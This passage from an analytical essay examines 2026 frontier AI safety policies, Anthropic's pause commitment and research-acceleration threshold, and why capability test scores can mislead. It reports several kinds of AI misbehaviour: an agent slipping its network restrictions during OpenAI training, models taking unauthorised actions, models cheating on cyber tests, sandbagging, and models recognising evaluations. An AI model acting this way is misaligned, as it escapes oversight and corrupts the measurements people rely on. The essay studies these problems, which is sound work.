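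Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but objects that people relied on the promise, including when deciding how much to support Anthropic, and that withdrawing it makes future promises by AI companies less believable. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, conceded part of this, writing that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, four months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

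Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn and argued that it made no sense to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if careful companies stop, careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky argued more generally that a company that makes a rigid promise before it understands the risks may later have to take burdensome steps that hardly reduce them. He had never presented the RSP as an unconditional promise to pause, and the primer had recommended an exit clause. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he thought the company should answer for having made the promise.

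Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. They had never thought a pause likely. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

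Competition is a serious reason not to pause alone, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023. Its promise already had an exit clause in case rivals were reckless, and Anthropic could have made the whole promise conditional on others making similar ones. That condition would have made the promise less useful for recruiting staff and answering critics.

### Did Anthropic manipulate the readings?

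Anthropic's incentive to underrate its models grew as the consequences of reaching a threshold became more burdensome, but there is no public evidence that it falsified a test result or deliberately made a model look weaker to avoid one. In the one case where the policy required much stronger safeguards, the company applied them before it was sure they were needed.

The measurements really were inconclusive, at least for biology, but this does not fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Under the old policy, it could have kept treating unclear cases as if they had crossed the threshold. It chose not to because the safeguards required at the next level would have been so burdensome, and perhaps impossible, while rivals carried on.

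Anthropic therefore mainly revised the rule. It dropped the sixfold margin, doubled the interval between tests, removed its promise to define the next level's tests, excluded more insiders and finally withdrew its commitment to pause. But it also added thresholds and new duties to publish. It made the changes openly, though not always prominently, and its board approved them under the policy's own procedure. The old rules did not require a pause when Anthropic removed them. Still, outsiders can place little reliance on a promise if whoever made it can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep, even if every measurement is made honestly.

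### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This was the company's second halt in three months (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety.

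The September halt began with a training run on the 20th, in which an AI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and internal work in which those models used tools. According to its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI made the decision because its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, had failed. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

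OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it had set teams of agents to look for other ways out and had fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That count starts with the incident, while the wider halt, which OpenAI announced around 25 September, lasted about six days.

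A published trigger probably did not cause the pause. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, only "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, and news reports of the pause do not mention that threshold or any other. They describe a security failure and a decision by the company. OpenAI may have consulted its framework privately, but it attributed the pause to a failure of its controls, not to a model's measured ability becoming too high.

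During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In August it had made a smaller pause of its own, suspending some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, according to *Axios* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of American reporting.

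These halts show that a leading developer will sometimes stop even when no threshold requires it to and its rivals have not stopped. They are weak evidence that a developer would accept the kind of pause Anthropic had promised. OpenAI had a specific flaw to fix and resumed training within two weeks, whereas a company waiting for security that nobody yet knows how to build might wait for years. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. In October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

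## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The policy that replaced Anthropic's promise to pause still has capability thresholds, and by late 2026 the company was close to or already past the one for AI models that speed up AI research. Each new model could help build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement, and dangerous abilities might then arrive before anyone had time to test for or guard against them.

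This threshold mainly describes how fast models improve, while most capability thresholds describe what a model can do. To know whether Anthropic has crossed it, somebody has to estimate how fast the company's models are improving, how fast they improved before AI helped much, and how much of the difference is due to AI.

### Twice the fastest earlier rate

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things has happened. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

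- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed, in the absence of significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

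Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic tripled its training compute and its algorithms became three times as efficient. Together these gains would be equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which the company would need to achieve in a single year.

This takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must provide the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of progress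 requires 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much work, rising to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

### What happens when Anthropic meets the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, but the policy pairs it with planned safeguards. Anthropic intends to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically examine its models for dangerous goals. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

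Its recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer at this point should be able to argue strongly that even the best-resourced governments could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not do so by misusing them. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.

A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the policy, so two firmer duties apply: the outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and the promises to delay, which depend on rivals.

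### How the definition changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute.

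The 2025 text defined the higher level against a fixed baseline, the average yearly growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model from early 2018 to early 2024. To reach that level, effective compute would have to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years of that period. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold.

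The July 2026 wording compares progress with the fastest earlier period instead of an average one, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It also doesn't state how fast that period was, so an outsider who knew exactly how quickly Anthropic's models were improving would still not know what number to compare that with.

Anthropic adjusted the definition twice after rewriting the policy in February 2026. It described the April change as mostly clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes. The July change established that AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year, but would now improve by only 5 without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI keeps the rate at 10, progress is twice what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic has not crossed the threshold.

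This exclusion is sensible because Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady rate suggests that other forces are still cancelling out the effect. But the change narrows the threshold, and it took effect one week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report. Anthropic did publish the revision, however, and the revision does not explain the later disagreement over whether the company had crossed the threshold, because that disagreement was about a rise in the overall rate.

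### The August 2026 Risk Report

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

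The next Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe AI had doubled its speed. The company judged that it had not yet met the threshold, but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

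The test scores behind this judgement were mixed. The report described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored clearly higher on another test, CoBench. Tests of individual research tasks were also becoming less informative because models were approaching the maximum scores.

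The report's cut-off date mattered because Anthropic was training new models quickly. Model 2 finished training in July, and Models 3 and 4 finished between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The August report could not have taken the scores of Models 3 and 4 into account.

### METR's two documents of 5 November

At the start of November, Anthropic warned prospective investors in a securities filing, quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and a separate review of the August Risk Report.

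METR compared the public Risk Report with a private version and other unpublished data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

For the assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using other evidence as well, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

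METR's best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This suggests that Anthropic had not met the threshold by the first route, which requires models that could replace all its researchers.

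### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes it at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

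In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate and much of the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

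Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But withholding the details means the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question where, by METR's own account, the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

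In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's rough calculation of the productivity gain needed to double progress. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

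### One set of data, several answers

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on choices about the calculation. In the following made-up examples, rates are in AECI points per year.

| Choice | Earlier or no-AI rate | Current rate | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average earlier rate as the baseline | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Fastest earlier rate as the baseline | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Released models only | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
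| Unreleased models included | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Rate without AI, if AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Rate without AI, if AI caused 50% of the speed-up | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |

The first two rows show why the baseline matters. METR compared recent progress with the general trend before October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest extended stretch. That stretch must have been at least as fast as the trend over the same period, so the policy's ratio could be lower than 1.9. METR also warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. But AI may already have been helping significantly by 2025, in which case the right baseline would be an earlier and possibly slower period.

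The analyst also chooses the date that separates "before" from "after". According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's method fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the second slope by the first. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration with several other shapes, including smooth curves. On a smooth curve the rate changes continually, so the ratio depends on which two periods the analyst compares.

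Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. A company that counted only released models could lower the result by delaying a release, even while its researchers were using the better model.

The last two rows concern the share of the acceleration credited to AI. If the rate has risen from 10 to 20 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI added 8 points and the rate without it would have been 12. Anthropic has doubled its earlier rate, but it is progressing only 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. Whether this meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. The policy requires that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80 percent seems substantial. But it also requires double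 the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that means the rate expected today without such help, which is 12 in this example, a rate of 20 is less than the required 24.

AECI may also mismeasure the acceleration because it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, while the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate. If progress on messier work has been slower, AECI overstates the acceleration. But METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, so the error could go either way.

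### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The estimate of 1.9 was close to 2, most of the acceleration seemed to come from AI, and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The estimate also covers a whole year, so if progress sped up during that year, the rate at the end was higher.

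This is a reasonable reading, but the public figures do not establish it. The confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, and nobody outside the company knows the fastest earlier rate. The policy also does not specify how certain Anthropic must be. The 2025 version required Anthropic to show that it was safely below the threshold, which an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would hardly have done. Under the 2026 wording, whether the threshold is met depends on what Anthropic determines, so an unclear result can leave it unmet.

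The word "expect" creates another difficulty. Anthropic can meet the first condition before progress has doubled, if it expects it to double. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold is close to saying it expects to, although "may" leaves room for doubt.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a determination by early December.

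### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

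Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before new models could help build their successors. Amodei proposed that a future law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could do so. The shorter wait gives Anthropic some time to examine a model before relying on it, and would leave the company less far behind if its rivals do not wait.

Amodei said the delay to pretraining was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and security, and that no incident had prompted it. Mathur's account of the announcement does not link the delay to the threshold for automated research. The policy would not have required a delay just because Anthropic had crossed that threshold, since its promises to delay also depend on rivals.

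The measures resemble the preparations the policy lists for this threshold, particularly the work on security and monitoring. Anthropic may have been preparing to cross it, or responding to a crossing it had not announced. It may also have been acting on Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up some speed, but much weaker evidence that the threshold works as a trigger.

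### Discretion or manipulation

Anthropic produces most of the test results behind AECI, defines the threshold, decides when it has met it, and controls which evidence outsiders can publish. Manipulation would mean using that control to get the answer it prefers, for example by leaving a strong model out of the index to flatten the trend, or by choosing a faster baseline because the old one gave a ratio of 2. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did either.

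Some of Anthropic's conduct suggests that it is not trying to hide a crossing. It invited METR in and supplied unreleased models' scores, which raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. It also warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, although a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose such risks. The incentive to hide a crossing is also weaker than under the old promise to pause, because the direct consequences are now mostly safeguards and reporting that Anthropic already plans. A crossing could bring unwelcome attention from regulators, but it would also advertise how quickly the company's technology was improving.

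The best reason for suspicion is METR's finding that the August report understated the acceleration. The understatement could be innocent, since the signs were mixed in July and the strongest new models came later. Anthropic may also have removed the most telling evidence from the public version to protect its methods. But selective disclosure could also explain it, and because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed.

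The evidence therefore indicates that Anthropic has wide discretion and has made incomplete disclosures, but it does not indicate manipulation. Anthropic could reduce its discretion by publishing the earlier rate it uses for comparison and stating which models count. Neither step would reveal how it speeds up its research.

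## Capability test scores as triggers

Developers check most capability thresholds partly by testing what a model can do. They usually want their models to score as high as possible, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score can spare them new safeguards or a delayed release.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Turning that promise into a decision takes four steps:

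1. Testers choose a set of tasks, such as 40 break-ins on simulated networks.
2. They try to bring out the model's full ability with suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. Researchers call this elicitation.
3. They compare the score with a cut-off, such as success on half the tasks.
4. The developer decides what the score means, considering the test's flaws and any other evidence.

Developers sometimes don't say what test result would trigger a commitment. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, included an exercise in which graders estimated how long the participants' work would have taken without the model. They estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected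 that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an estimate of 20 or 30 days would have been enough.

Judgement can also replace a test. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers. They said the model could not do that work.

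### Chance and the choice of runs

Even with a fixed cut-off, a score depends partly on luck. Suppose a model succeeds on 55 percent of a type of task, and the developer must act if it solves at least 20 out of 40. On average it will solve 22, but it will solve 19 or fewer about 21 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below the cut-off rises to 1 − (1 − 0.21)³, or about 51 percent.

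Using the highest score instead would almost never miss this model, but would also flag many models below the cut-off. The table compares the model above with one whose true success rate is 45 percent, assuming luck on one task does not affect the others.

| What the developer counts | 55% model scores below the cut-off | 45% model reaches the cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single run | 21% | 32% |
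| Lowest of three runs | 51% | 3% |
| Average of three runs | 12% | 16% |
| Highest of three runs | 1% | 68% |

Averaging reduces both errors, and so does a longer test. With 400 tasks, the 55 percent model would score below the cut-off only about 2 percent of the time.

The number of attempts matters even more when a test consists of one long task. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a new version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed it before. If the model's true success rate was 30 percent, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of seeing it fail every time.

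The timing of AISI's test mattered too, because the new version outperformed the one from a month earlier.

### How hard the testers try

Testers may underestimate a model's ability if they prompt it badly, give it poor tools or stop it too soon. Many models also refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. AISI therefore disabled the models' safeguards when testing them on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. AISI built this network without deliberately including a way in.

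AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

In its tests that spring, AISI had capped some attempts at 2.5 million tokens, which made models easier to compare but understated what they could do. A tester who applied that cap to Zero Energy would have stopped a typical run after about 3 percent of the tokens it needed, and would probably have concluded that the model couldn't break in. In other attack simulations, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

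AISI thinks better software around the model or help from a person could improve the Zero Energy results. It called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Better tools don't always make a measurable difference. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming with its models, and found no significant improvement over METR's own set-up, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. But METR's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain.

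Thorough testing takes time and money, so a company with a release date has honest reasons to stop early. A company that wanted a low score could stop at the same point. In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic failed to use some basic prompting techniques, which shows how easily testing can fall short without any apparent plan to lower the score.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the air around a pollution monitor, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A model's ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, including its reasoning, and in its internal activity.

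The newest models appear to consider very often that they might be under evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests, reports signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic looked for these signs using tools that examine a model's internal activity.

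These figures don't show how far a score is wrong, because noticing a test causes no error if the model behaves as it would have anyway. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

It is hard to predict whether models will behave better or worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. A trigger, however, compares a model's score with a fixed cut-off, so ranking models correctly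 is not enough.

More realistic tests help, at least for a while. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., April 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from records of real use. OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to spot, so testers have to keep making tests more realistic.

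Most of this evidence concerns how models tend to behave, whereas a capability test measures what they can do. Awareness alone does not make a model worse at solving problems, so it lowers a capability score only if the model also uses less than its full effort.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A person could instruct the model to do this, or it could do so without instruction. According to Kumari's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model with goals its developers did not intend might underperform to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring.

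AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 advanced models. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. That is reassuring about the models of 2025, but newer models recognise tests more often, and testers cannot easily detect deliberate underperformance when it succeeds.

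The same month, AISI published an experiment testing how well researchers can detect underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models using ten detection methods, but could not reliably tell them from the others. Methods that examined the models' internal activity looked more promising than methods that examined only their answers, but the first team could still defeat them.

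Further training was much better at bringing out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full scores. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

This distinction matters less for a trigger than for an investigation, because a developer that promises to act on a model's ability can use the higher score without establishing why the first one was low. But the experiment involved only five models, all deliberately trained to underperform, so it is weaker evidence about a model that learned to underperform by accident. A demonstration also requires somebody who can solve the task, and there may be no such person for the hardest tasks.

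Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that this might be wrong and that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes. METR and AISI cannot rule out either possibility from scores alone. Researchers also look for signs of underperformance in the text of a model's reasoning, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

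### Scores that are too high

Training a model on problems similar to those in a test can inflate its score, particularly when the test contains few tasks of an important kind.

*How to game the METR plot* gives an example from METR's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR estimated that its success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks that took only 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks that took people two to four hours, and these failures pulled the whole fitted curve down. Most of the six came from hacking contests, so a developer that trained its model on such contests could have raised the estimate a lot with a few extra successes. The model would have become better at hacking, but not necessarily at other work that takes people three hours.

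Models can also get high scores by breaking the rules. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity tests, such as searching the internet for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models attempted it in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs without being prompted to. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. A tester who counts a copied answer as a success will overstate the model's ability to do the task, though a model that breaks into another system to get the answer has shown an ability that is itself dangerous.

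A single test can both overstate and understate a model's capabilities. In Zero Energy, a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which made the task easier. The simulated company also had no one watching for intruders, as a real company probably would. These flaws make the result less conclusive about real networks, even if more computation or better tools would have raised the models' performance.

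### When models outgrow the tests

A test can measure a model's limits only if the model fails some of it. This limitation affects METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and the model had solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

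With an interval this wide, the effect of a promise to pause at 40 hours would depend on its rule for uncertain cases. The developer would have to pause if the rule required it to show that the model was below the threshold, but not if the rule required a pause only after proof that the model had reached it.

METR tried to keep up by expanding its test in January from 170 tasks to 228, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But GPT-5's estimated time horizon also rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A model could therefore cross a threshold expressed in hours because the tester had improved the test.

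The additional tasks did not help for long. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on abilities relevant to AI research, which they describe as "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in one of these tasks, and that METR's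 staff found none of the results useful. Models have more difficulty reaching the top score on such tasks, but the scores depend on the markers' opinions.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the typical difference between people could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better suited to measuring a trend than to deciding whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

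Equal steps along the time-horizon scale also do not represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets an early warning at a tenth of a dangerous time horizon may have much less time to prepare at some points on the scale than at others.

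New tests are also expensive and slow to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it did so when AISI first tested them on it. The test clearly separates those models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot measure how much stronger a later model is if that model also succeeds every time.

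### Has a developer lowered a score on purpose?

None of this evidence shows a developer deliberately lowering a score to avoid a commitment. The underperformance that AISI documented came from experiments in which researchers prompted or trained models to underperform. Disputes over real decisions have mostly concerned judgement. For example, Mowshowitz's main objection to Anthropic's decisions about Mythos 5.2 was that the company still did not treat its threshold for automated research as crossed, days after METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz did not accuse Anthropic of falsifying the scores.

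Developers also have reasons not to depress scores. The skills that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for, and a company advertising the best programming model would struggle to explain why that model did badly at finding security flaws. AISI and METR test some of the same models, so a developer's falsely low result might conflict with theirs. That check is weaker for models a company uses only internally, and it fails if the outside testers make the same mistakes or the model underperforms for them too.

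The suspicion that a company got a low score on purpose is hard to dismiss because the simplest ways to do it require no false figures. A company can stop testing early, use a small budget or rely on the one run that went badly. Careless testers do all of these things by accident, so someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether they were deliberate.

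## The 2026 proposal to limit AI models by how well they predict text

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits tied partly to how well their models predict text. Developers would promise to stay short of a first limit until they had passed a specific milestone in overseeing their models. One possible milestone is finding something to succeed chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on further limits.

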